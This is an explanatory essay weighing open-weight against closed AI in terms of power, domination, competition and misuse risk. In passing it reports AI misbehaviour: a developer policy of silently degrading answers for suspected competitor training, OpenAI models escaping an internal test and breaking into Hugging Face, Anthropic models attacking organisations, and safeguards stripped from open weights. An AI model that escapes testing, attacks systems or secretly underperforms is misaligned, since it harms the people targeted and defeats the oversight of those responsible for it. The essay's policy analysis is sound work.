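# Whether open-source AI leads to a good distributed future

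## What is open in open-source AI, and what the dispute is about

Open-source artificial intelligence is AI that people other than its developer can download, run, study and change. The term comes from open-source software, whose authors publish their source code for anyone to reuse. Companies and journalists apply it loosely to AI, usually when developers have published a trained model but much less about how they trained it. Most of the strongest models of this kind come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their most capable models but do not let customers download them.

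AI may take over a large share of economic, scientific and military work, so control of it could become a main source of power. Some people think models that anyone can download and run are the best protection against concentration of power, where a few companies, governments or people can decide for everyone else and nobody can easily check them. They want a distributed future, with AI in many hands. Others share at least part of that aim but doubt that open release would achieve it. The strength of each argument depends a good deal on what a download contains.

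### A model in a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants AI to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes. It needs a language model, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn one text into another. Together, the weights determine what the model does.

Developers set a model's weights by training it. They start with random weights and run the model over an enormous collection of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After trillions of fragments, the model can write fluently and has learned a good deal of medicine. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on grades given to its own answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests.

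All this takes compute, meaning chips and the time to run them. A finished model needs far less compute each time it drafts a letter, but even that can be out of reach. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* (2026). The hospital would more likely pick a model like Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, which fits on a single high-end chip when compressed.

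The hospital can then retrain the model by starting from the downloaded weights and training further on a few thousand of its own letters, until the model picks up the local abbreviations and layout. This produces a derivative model for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. The hospital could also use distillation, which means having a large model write letters for thousands of invented patients and training a small model to imitate those letters. Distillation requires only the large model's answers, not its weights, so people can do it to closed models too. Developers who object usually appeal to their terms of service, because lawyers disagree on whether copyright covers weights, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on the market for open models.

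### What the hospital can inspect, change, keep and be denied

The hospital has roughly three ways to get its model. With a closed service, the weights stay on the developer's or a licensed host's machines, and the hospital sends its notes there. With an open-weight release, the hospital can keep the weights on its own machines. A fully open release also includes the training code and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild the system.

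| | Closed service | Open-weight release | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The answers, and whatever documents the developer publishes | Also the weights, and what happens inside the model on any input | Also the training code and a full account of the data |
| Change | The instructions; the weights only where the provider offers retraining | The weights, by retraining, merging or compressing | Also the training process, given enough compute |
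| Keep | Nothing after the provider retires the model | A working copy, for as long as the hospital has hardware | Also the means to build an equivalent model |
| Be denied | Access, particular requests, older versions | Later versions, and any use that the licence forbids | Later versions |

Users of closed services can lose access or be refused it in practice. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) says Anthropic will retire Claude Fable 5.2 no earlier than 9 November 2027, and a hospital that relied on that model for its letters might then have to switch to another. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, mainly to organisations that pass its verification. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came under cyberattack, it turned to closed models for help,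 but their safeguards blocked the requests, @IT reports. It defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), users of open weights can host the model privately without sending data back to its developer, adapt it to their tasks, and build on a base that no provider can alter or withdraw. Private hosting may be the deciding factor for a hospital with patient records. But the hospital also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026) lists infrastructure, cybersecurity, software updates and legal compliance, and a hospital that neglects these could expose its patients' records.

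Actual releases do not fit neatly into the three columns. Some developers publish weights under a licence that lets people copy and change the model but forbids listed uses. Others publish some of the code or a partial account of the data. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) reports support among researchers for grading the openness of each component instead of labelling the whole model open or closed. Even specialists use the terms differently. The research firm RedMonk (2026) counts a model as "fully open" if it carries a recognised open-source software licence, even if the developer discloses nothing about the training data.

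### Four freedoms, and why weights are not source code

The stricter meaning goes back to the free software movement of the 1980s, a reaction to companies that sold programs without source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. The movement's GNU Project names four essential freedoms: to run a program, to study and change it, to redistribute exact copies, and to distribute modified versions. According to Paris and colleagues, the promoters of the later term "open source" wanted to keep the practices and drop the politics that put companies off. Free software aims to protect users against corporate interests, while open source offers a set of working practices that can also serve profit. Both motives are present among supporters of open AI today.

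The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, published the *Open Source AI Definition* 1.0 in October 2024. Under this definition, an AI system is open source if people may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

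Code and data are required because weights differ from source code. A programmer with the source of a billing program can find the line that calculates a discount and change it. According to All Things Open, source code consists of explicit instructions, whereas training data influences a model through patterns. Weights hold what the model learned from those patterns, spread over billions of numbers, and no line in them corresponds to a rule about drug doses. They are still easier to modify than an ordinary program without its source, because the hospital can change the model's behaviour by retraining it, without anyone's help. Researchers can also trace what happens inside a model as it answers, and some safety research depends on this.

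The weights do not show how the developer made them. The hospital cannot tell from them whether the training text included outdated dosage guidelines or underrepresented patients like its own, or whether the model scored well on a medical exam because the questions were in the data. It can only test the model for signs of these problems. So downloading the weights gives people almost all of the freedom to run and share the model, most of the freedom to modify it, and only part of the freedom to study it.

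The Open Source Initiative's definition lets developers describe training data they cannot share instead of publishing it. A hospital, for example, could fully describe the patient records used to train a model but could not lawfully give them to strangers. Paris and colleagues cite critics who consider this too lenient. Even so, few developers of prominent models meet the standard. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in its September 2026 report and found the required data recipe in none of them, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no obvious reason to understate their openness. Arguments about open-source AI are therefore nearly always about open-weight models, and those that rely on outsiders being able to audit or rebuild a system need further support before they apply to such models.

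### Two facts that both sides accept

A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a closed model can repair it, ban the users who exploit it, or switch the model off. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options after an open release, because anyone can strip out the safeguards, share copies and run them where nobody is watching. The hospital benefits from this permanence because its letters keep coming even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its prices or falls under sanctions. But it also protects attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai cannot remove that ability from copies people already have.

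The other fact is that training a capable model takes a lot of compute and money. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second without a break would need about 184 years. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's closed model of August 2025, is more than ten times higher, though Epoch marks it as speculative. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's general index of capability, which suggests that catching up takes much less compute than leading. Even the smaller amount is beyond most universities, hospitals and volunteer groups. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the Chinese releases, cites reported funding of more than $7 billion for DeepSeek in a single round and about $2 billion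 for Moonshot AI.

Supporters of open release conclude that publication is the only way most communities will ever get a capable model, and that nobody can take it back afterwards. Critics conclude from the same costs that these communities would depend on a handful of donors who can stop giving.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How useful or harmful a release can be depends partly on how close it comes to the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figure. It takes each leading open model's combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags depend on the date of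 measurement. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow daily until a better open model appears. Epoch AI, using its own index, found in May that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

The gap between open and closed models seems larger in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026), an October study from Epoch, found that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. It used an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack from a known weakness. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months using its own tests. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. On simulated corporate networks, where a model must carry out a long attack unaided,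 it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The October figure does not show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch and AISI tested different models on different tasks.

All these estimates may somewhat understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open developers tune their models more aggressively to well-known benchmarks. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models. The comparisons also generally use the largest open models, which run on machines that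 few users own. In Mozilla's figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader, the best that fits on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind.

Whether a lag of some months matters depends on what the model is used for. Analysts cited by @IT argue that the useful test is whether a model is good enough for the job, and they think open models became good enough for much practical work between April and July 2026. A hospital can draft letters with an older model, but a security team needs a current one if its attackers have one, and a country worried about falling behind its rivals may need one too.

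### Use, change and direction

Who can use AI, who can change it, and who decides how it develops are separate questions, though people often argue as if openness settled all three. Use depends on price and hardware as much as on openness. Google offers a free tier for one of its closed Gemini 4 models, and far more people can use that than can run a 1.56-terabyte download that needs a rack of chips.

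Open weights make the clearest difference when a user wants to change the model. They give the hospital user control, meaning it can inspect its model, alter it and keep running it without anyone's permission. How much it can do depends on its staff and compute, but no provider can stop it from trying by closing its account.

A hospital can have full control over its own model and still have no influence on where the technology is heading. Whoever pays to train the next leading model decides what it will learn, what it will be good at, which requests it will decline and whether the public will get the weights. Meta published its Llama models for years and then kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed. Everyone who had downloaded Llama still had it, but they had no say in the decision. When this happens with ordinary software, the community can keep developing the last open version. With AI,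 it can retrain the last open version, but the next generation requires a training run that it probably cannot afford.

The dispute is about the effects of open release over decades. Supporters, including the companies behind an industry letter of July 2026 against restricting open models, claim that copies nobody can withdraw keep power dispersed, because users can always refuse a dominant provider's terms. Critics claim that power stays with those who own the compute and train the next model, and that companies and states publish weights for their own ends and will stop when it suits them. They also argue that hundreds of separate projects scatter money and talent that a common effort could use better, that ethical conditions rarely survive copying and retraining, and that after enough copies nobody answers for the harm. Supporters dispute each of these points and reply that closed developers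 also have commercial interests and may be no easier to hold to account. Much of the disagreement arises because critics tend to compare open release with well-governed institutions that could control access in the public interest, while supporters compare it with the companies and governments that control access now.

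## The case for distributed, user-controlled AI

The main argument for open release is about power. Supporters put it in different ways, and few of them spell out every step, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. People, companies and governments will come to depend on AI.
2. Anyone who can withdraw or change what others depend on has power over them.
3. A promise to use that power well does not remove it.
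4. A copy that users hold themselves does remove it, because nobody else can withdraw or change it.
5. So people who want to limit that power should want AI that users can hold copies of.

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks calls the alternative to distributed, user-controlled AI "digital feudalism", in which people rely on services they cannot meaningfully inspect, adapt or control.

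### Three weeks without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models kept working. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

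Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, compared Fable to a drug after losing access to it, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. One founder's remark is weak evidence that society depends on AI, but some European lawmakers were alarmed enough to call the American power to shut off access a "kill switch".

Customers had no say in the order, and Anthropic got little explanation for it. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it thought the flaw was minor. Anthropic believes governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but said this order did not follow one. Customers who trusted Anthropic's intentions had therefore also been relying on the government's intentions.

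Using several suppliers gives some protection. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would cut off the coding tool Cursor because SpaceX had bought its parent company. But OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic's and Google's remained available, according to Under30CEO's *Vendor Lock In Bites as OpenAI Cuts Off Cursor*. Using several suppliers gives less protection against government restrictions. In June, OpenAI was also limiting its newest model to vetted partners at Washington's request, so a foreign customer could have been denied the best models of two American suppliers in the same month, while an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept running.

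### A kind master is still a master

Many people would see no problem as long as the provider behaves well. They are relying on negative liberty, the idea that people are free if nobody stops them from doing what they want. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defends an older idea, freedom as non-domination, which comes from the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party). On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does.

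The usual example is a slave whose kind master leaves the slave alone. The slave still has to keep the master happy, because the kindness could end at any time. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's image of the freedom the slave lacks, which requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with few consequences.

A hospital that uses a closed model to write its discharge letters is in a very mild version of this position. It may get excellent service for years. But if the provider can change how the model writes or close the account without having to give a reason, the hospital has a reason to stay on good terms with the provider, and perhaps to keep its complaints private.

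Scholars have applied Pettit's idea to AI, though not to argue for open weights. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, imagines a superintelligent machine that cares about people. It could still override their choices at will, so they would live like the pets of a kind owner. Sparrow concludes that anyone who expects AI research to produce superintelligence should reconsider doing that research. Publishing the weights would not address this worry, because the machine itself would have the power no matter who held a copy.

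Hamilton is concerned with the power of companies. Someone shopping online for an engagement ring may open a private browser window so that targeted ads don't spoil the surprise. The shopper behaves differently because of what the advertising system might do, even though no one has interfered. Hamilton argues that people cannot escape this power by leaving the services, because avoiding them entirely means giving up a great deal, and those who leave still live under politicians whom other users elected under the influence of the same algorithms.

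Pettit does not treat all power as domination, since a government can make laws without dominating its citizens if they can effectively contest its decisions. He lists three ways to reduce domination: protect the weak, regulate how the strong use their resources, or give the weak resources of their own. Open weights give the weak a new resource, while a law requiring providers to give notice, explain refusals and hear appeals would regulate the strong. Hamilton wants users to have more control over algorithms but puts more weight on political institutions, including ones that reach across borders. So even if promises are not enough, users may not need their own copies, because enforceable duties might also work if somebody could be relied on to enforce them.

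### Who gave the companies the right to decide?

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to closed developers on grounds of legitimacy. He grants that many people who lead these companies are thoughtful and serious, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". His example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade its product's answers when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski thinks the deeper problem remained because the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

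Defenders of closed development could reply that public criticism worked, but it could only work once outsiders knew about the policy, and users would have had trouble spotting the degraded answers themselves. A developer cannot degrade a copy that is already on someone else's machine. It could train a model to behave the same way before release, and this would be hard to see in the weights, but outsiders could test for it and retrain the model without asking the developer.

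Konwinski supports openness within limits. He takes seriously the danger that AI could help people develop biological weapons, and he proposes a research commons in which public and philanthropic money would let scientists work at the frontier without joining a private lab. His precedent is the internet, where open protocols let people build new services without asking telecom companies for permission. But anyone could adopt an internet protocol cheaply, while he estimates that a new frontier model costs billions and concedes that a commons would not match the largest labs' budgets. He hopes tighter budgets would push its researchers towards methods the big labs overlook. He also believes that legitimacy comes from broad participation, and downloading a finished model is a fairly weak form of participation.

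### Buterin's four benefits

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes openness as a general test for new technology. In *I support it only if it's open source* (2025), he considers people who fear that life extension, genetic enhancement and space travel will mostly serve the rich and powerful. He suggests that they support a technology only if its developers make it open. He expects four benefits from openness, and AI delivers some of them better than others.

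One argument for distributed, user-controlled AI is equal access. Buterin notes that many products, including drugs, are expensive because they cost a lot to invent, even though each additional unit is cheap to make. If the invention is open, anyone can make the product, and competition brings the price down. Model weights are also very cheap to copy. But few users own the hardware that the largest models need, so open release helps most where people can buy that hardware or rent it from a host.

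Openness also gives people an equal chance to become producers. Buterin contrasts this with aid that hands over finished goods and leaves people with no new skills. A hospital that retrains a model learns something about building AI, and so does any local firm that helps it. But Buterin wants people to be able to produce at every point in the supply chain. The AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open AI, acknowledges that the institutions behind open-weight models typically still make the core decisions about training data, objectives and design.

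Buterin's third benefit is verifiability, meaning that outsiders can check whether a product is what its maker claims. Ideally, he writes, developers would publish how they made the product as well as the product itself. Few developers of open-weight models do, which limits what outsiders can verify. Elizabeth Seger, of the British think tank Demos, pointed out on a Carnegie Council podcast that much of the potential harm requires only the weights, while many of the benefits also require training code and details of how the model was built.

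Buterin's case is strongest on lock-in. The maker of an open product, such as a model whose weights users have downloaded, cannot remotely remove its features or make it useless by going bankrupt, and its owners can repair it themselves or hire somebody else to do it.

### Competition, control and single points of failure

In July 2026, a large group of technology companies made a more commercial version of this case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Many of them sell products that run on or alongside open models. They argue that open weights increase competition among cloud services, chips and applications as well as among model developers. When anyone may host a model, customers who dislike one host's prices can switch to another without changing models. With a closed model, they can choose only the developer or a host it has licensed.

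The signatories also want customers to keep what they build. A hospital might spend two years adapting a closed model through its provider's service and then find that it cannot take the result elsewhere. If it had retrained an open model, it would own the improved version.

The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. With Fable 5, for example, one order shut out every customer at once. But all copies of a popular open model share its faults. The signatories also admit that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need strong models too. They also ask policymakers to expand access to compute and pay for shared datasets and tools, so they evidently do not think permission to download is enough.

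### LeCun and the diverse press

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is more worried about what people will read and believe. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun predicted that people will eventually get all their information through AI assistants, partly on devices such as smart glasses. He argued that every assistant has biases, and that cultures, languages and democracies will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies make all the assistants. In his view, people need a wide variety of assistants for the same reason they need a wide variety of newspapers.

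LeCun thinks people need access to several AI assistants because none can be unbiased, even if its makers try hard to be fair. With only one assistant, even an excellent one, people would struggle to notice its bias, just as a newspaper's slant is hard to notice without another newspaper to compare it with.

LeCun accepts that most countries cannot train a leading language model on their own. He helped start Project Tapestry, whose partners plan to train one together. Each partner would keep its data, train on its own machines if it has any, and send the others only the resulting numbers, which they would combine into a shared model. Anyone could then retrain that model for a particular language or set of values. If this works, the partners will help make the next model as well as use it. But all the resulting assistants would be built from the same model, so their diversity would depend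 on how much retraining can change what it has learned.

LeCun also compares restricting AI with restricting the printing press. He did so at the United Nations and, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), when he criticised the June order. But a press only reproduces what people write, whereas a model such as GLM-5.3 can build working cyberattacks. LeCun believes that people greatly overstate such dangers, and someone who disagrees has little reason to accept the comparison.

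### Agents that serve their users

An assistant's loyalty matters more once the assistant acts on its user's behalf. AI agents are programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks, such as ordering groceries or answering email. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes agents by whom they serve. A platform agent follows the business interests of the company that controls it, such as a search company or an online shop. An agent advocate acts only for its user, as a lawyer should act for a client.

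A platform agent asked to book a hotel could favour hotels that pay its owner, and a user who no longer compares hotels would probably not notice. After a few years, the agent would also know the user so well that any replacement would seem clumsy. An advocate working for the user could search many sites, protect the user's data and negotiate with the hotel's own agent. Kapoor and colleagues say, in much the same terms as Pettit, that people are subject to a self-interested go-between's arbitrary power when they can deal with each other only through it, but not when they have loyal representatives.

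Kapoor and colleagues think open weights are likely to be essential for building AI agents that act as users' advocates. A small company could build an advocate on a closed model, but the supplier might change its strategy, and users would have no guarantee of whose interests the agent served. Kapoor and colleagues also see obstacles to the open approach. Access to the best open models still depends on company executives and, for Chinese models, ultimately on the Communist Party's leaders. Licences may forbid agents that take revenue from the developer's own platform. Few users will build their own agents, so most will rely on companies that face the same temptations as today's platforms. Researchers are also far from knowing how to guarantee that an agent acts in its user's interests, even when the user holds the weights.

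Running costs are another obstacle. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues expected that agents good enough for the job would need more computing power than personal devices could provide for some time, so they called for affordable public compute as well as public models. Useful models now fit on a single high-end chip, but they trail the best closed model by much more than the largest open models do.

In the Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, Alex Komoroske, who runs the start-up Common Tools, accepts that models may have to be centralised because they cost so much. He wants users to own their context instead, meaning the memories and personal information that make an assistant useful to them. If people could take this context from one provider to another, no provider would have much hold over them. This would be cheaper than running a large model at home and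 could reach far more people, but it helps only while some acceptable provider is willing to serve them. If none were, they could fall back on an open-weight model.

### Does owning a copy end the dependence?

Owning a copy of a model largely ends the hospital's dependence on the developer if that model is all it needs. But if the hospital has to keep up with others, the developer can hurt it by not releasing the next model. Pettit's definition of domination concerns interference in choices that people are already in a position to make, so a developer that stops publishing does not clearly dominate anyone, though it might still leave a security team worse off against attackers with newer models.

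Even an ageing copy of an open model limits what the provider of a closed model can charge. Suppose the newest closed model is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital, and the open model it already runs is worth $80,000 a year after running costs. The provider can then charge at most $20,000 a year, because at any higher price the hospital would be better off keeping its copy. Without the copy or another supplier, the provider could charge up to $100,000. This protection shrinks as closed models improve, unless someone releases a better open model.

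Governments also keep much of their power, because they can stop companies from releasing new open models even though they cannot recall every copy of existing ones. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models at the level of Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them to be open either.

A copy also gives control to its owner, who is often not the person it affects. A patient has no more say over a letter written by the hospital's own model than over one from a closed service, and Hamilton's point about voters applies too. Pettit's definition of domination even fits a criminal who can use an untraceable copy to interfere in other people's lives with impunity. Buterin seems aware of this, since in a later essay, summarised in ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he lists uncontrolled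 civil society alongside states and corporations as a power that people fear.

A copy therefore only prevents the developer from withdrawing or secretly altering the model a user already has, provided the user can get hardware and the law allows the model's use. Supporters need something more, such as Konwinski's commons or LeCun's shared training, to address power over the next model.

### Trustworthy gatekeepers and Buterin's sorting rule

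One objection is that a well-run gatekeeper could give people most of the benefits of AI while preventing dangerous uses. Seger said the most convincing argument she had heard for corporate control was that an extremely dangerous model is easier to regulate when only three or four bodies control it. She was not sure she accepted it, and she pointed to intermediate options, such as a developer letting outsiders retrain a model through a controlled service, or keeping it closed at first and opening it after studying its effects.

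Buterin acknowledges that giving everyone nuclear weapons would end nuclear inequality but almost certainly lead to billions of deaths. He therefore sorts technologies by the kind of danger they pose. He suggests developing a technology openly when the danger is that the strong will use it to dominate the weak. If anyone could use it to harm everyone, so that only strict central control would feel safe, he suggests considering not developing it at all and investing in safer alternatives. Neither suggestion relies on gatekeepers, because he doubts that trustworthy ones exist, especially where armed forces are involved.

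His main example is the Soviet Union, which joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme that included work on anthrax, smallpox and plague. A 1990 memo to Mikhail Gorbachev still left out some of the facts, so the programme's managers had misled their own leaders as well as the world.

The example shows that a state can break its word for years without being stopped. It is weaker evidence against gatekeepers, because the Soviet Union broke a treaty that banned developing these weapons at all, which is the approach Buterin recommends for such technologies. The treaty also had no inspectors. A better test would be an organisation that gives doctors or researchers access to a dangerous technology, keeps others out and submits to outside inspection, but Buterin does not examine one.

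Buterin is more persuasive about relations between countries. He argues that national governments will control most gatekeepers and may have reasons to treat their own citizens equally, but that no powerful body has a mandate to secure equal access for people elsewhere. Ten months after he wrote this, the US government used nationality to decide who could have access. He also argues that a rule of openness is easy to understand and check. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a model's weights, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether a gatekeeper is treating applicants fairly.

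The sorting rule is hard to apply to AI, because the same model can help a company dominate its customers and help a criminal attack a hospital. Buterin would not push forward superintelligent AI, weapons, or research that makes viruses more dangerous, so his essay does not support releasing AI regardless of how powerful it is. But he does not say how powerful a model must be before it should not be released.

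For some technologies, Buterin proposes open knowledge with legal limits on use. For example, he would like scientists to develop geoengineering openly, because redirecting a river is easy to detect and laws and treaties can stop it. Running a downloaded model on a private machine is much harder to detect, so limits on its use would be harder to enforce. Preventing anyone from building superintelligence would also require an authority that could find out who was training very large models and stop them. That authority would hold much of the power that Buterin is reluctant to trust to gatekeepers.

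## Two cases against relying on open release

Some critics of open release ask when a model is too dangerous to publish, a question Buterin leaves unanswered. They think developers who publish such a model share responsibility for what people do with it. Others think supporters expect too much of open release, because the companies that already had the compute, data and customers keep them.

### Giving something away for good

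Imagine two companies that sell a chemical farmers use as fertiliser and terrorists use in bombs. One checks who its customers are, looks into strange orders and can stop deliveries. The other leaves drums of the chemical by the roadside with a notice forbidding misuse. If somebody makes a bomb from a roadside drum, the bomber is mainly to blame, but the company shares the blame because it could foresee this and gave up every means of preventing it.

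In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made a similar argument about AI. They thought openness had done more good than harm so far, and they did not claim that any model of the time was too dangerous to publish. But they expected that some later models could help people build biological weapons or attack power grids. They recommended that developers not publish the weights of such models, at least until society had better defences.

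Safeguards can be very easy to remove. Seger and colleagues point out that deleting one line of code was enough to remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Retraining can also teach a model dangerous skills, although this takes more expertise and suitable data. Misuse can also be cheap. They estimate that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but at most six cents to run on a 750-word prompt.

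How much responsibility a developer bears also depends on how much difference its release makes. An attacker who can already get a similar model gains little from another one. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) recounts an early case. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version as too dangerous. By June, a graduate student named Connor Leahy had reproduced it, but he kept his copy private, hoping that developers would agree on safety norms before somebody built something truly dangerous. In August, researchers at Brown University also reproduced GPT-2 and published their version, reasoning that many others could reproduce it too. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

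OpenAI's caution delayed the release of GPT-2 for some months and probably prevented little harm. But although a student could copy GPT-2, very few organisations could train an equivalent of today's leading models. Whoever first publishes such a model therefore makes a bigger difference, at least for the months until somebody else catches up.

Widder and colleagues also ask why selling access to a powerful model should be safer than publishing it. The usual answer is that the seller can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it has to notice the misuse first. In July 2026, OpenAI's own closed models broke into Hugging Face after escaping from an internal test in which the company had reduced their refusals. OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). Anthropic later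 reported that its models had attacked three organisations, and it too noticed only days or weeks afterwards, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. Like the chemical company that checks its orders, a closed developer can stop some harm, and it is to blame if it doesn't check for misuse.

### Why Linux may be a poor guide

Supporters of open-source AI often point to the success of open-source software such as Linux, an operating system that thousands of people improved together and that now competes with Windows. Seger and colleagues acknowledge this success but doubt that all the benefits of open-source software carry over to AI.

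AI models differ most clearly from ordinary software in how they are repaired. Programmers can usually fix a software bug completely and send out the fix as an automatic update. Researchers often cannot tell which part of a model causes a fault, and retraining tends to reduce bad behaviour without eliminating it. Users also have less reason to install the fix, because a safety update often removes something the model used to do, while a software update normally protects the person who installs it. Somebody who makes nude art with an image generator, for example, might avoid an update that blocks nudity. Meanwhile, other developers may have built the faulty model into dozens of products. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publication helps attackers more with AI than with software, but supporters of open release dispute this.

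They are more positive about outside scrutiny. Models develop abilities that their developers did not plan and may not discover for months, and some appear only after retraining. Outsiders with the weights can look for these abilities if they have the compute to run the model.

Seger and colleagues find a similar pattern with innovation, where publishing weights helps people use a model in new ways more than it helps them build a more capable one.

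As for control, Seger and colleagues distinguish who develops AI, who uses it, who profits from it and who governs it. They think open release widens participation in development the most and in governance the least. After all, a company usually decides alone whether to publish a model, even though the decision affects everybody.

### Sharing less than everything

If openness has several purposes, developers may be able to serve each of them more safely in other ways. Seger and colleagues suggest that a developer could first offer a weaker version through its own service, then release stronger ones as it learns how people misuse them. Vetted researchers could download the weights. Outside auditors could test models before release, and members of the public could earn rewards for reporting dangerous behaviour. OpenAI tried such rewards with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions,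 but these revealed little that its own testers had missed.

The paper acknowledges that these options have weaknesses. Gradual release delays the benefits and lets less careful competitors take customers. Selected researchers may leak what they receive. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights were on the internet within about a week. A developer may also favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it, so Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide who gets access.

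To give the public more say, they propose citizens' assemblies on major decisions, or a "golden share" that can outvote all of a company's other shares. A trust run by a committee of ordinary people, perhaps chosen by lot, would hold the share. They also argue that people can benefit from a system without using it themselves. For instance, a small team could run a drug-discovery model that might also design poisons, and everyone could have the medicines it finds.

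All this would give a hospital some of what it gets from open weights, but the hospital would still need somebody's permission to start and perhaps to continue. Supporters of open release who care most about preventing domination see that need for permission as the main problem with closed models. They would have to decide whether freedom from a gatekeeper is worth the danger, and it might well be for a model that drafts letters but not for one that designs viruses.

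### What Amodei proposed

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies had responded with their letter in support of open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", noting that they are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers and cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them.

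Amodei mainly worries that an authoritarian government could build more powerful models than the United States has, then use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks it makes no difference whether such a government publishes its weights. The most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

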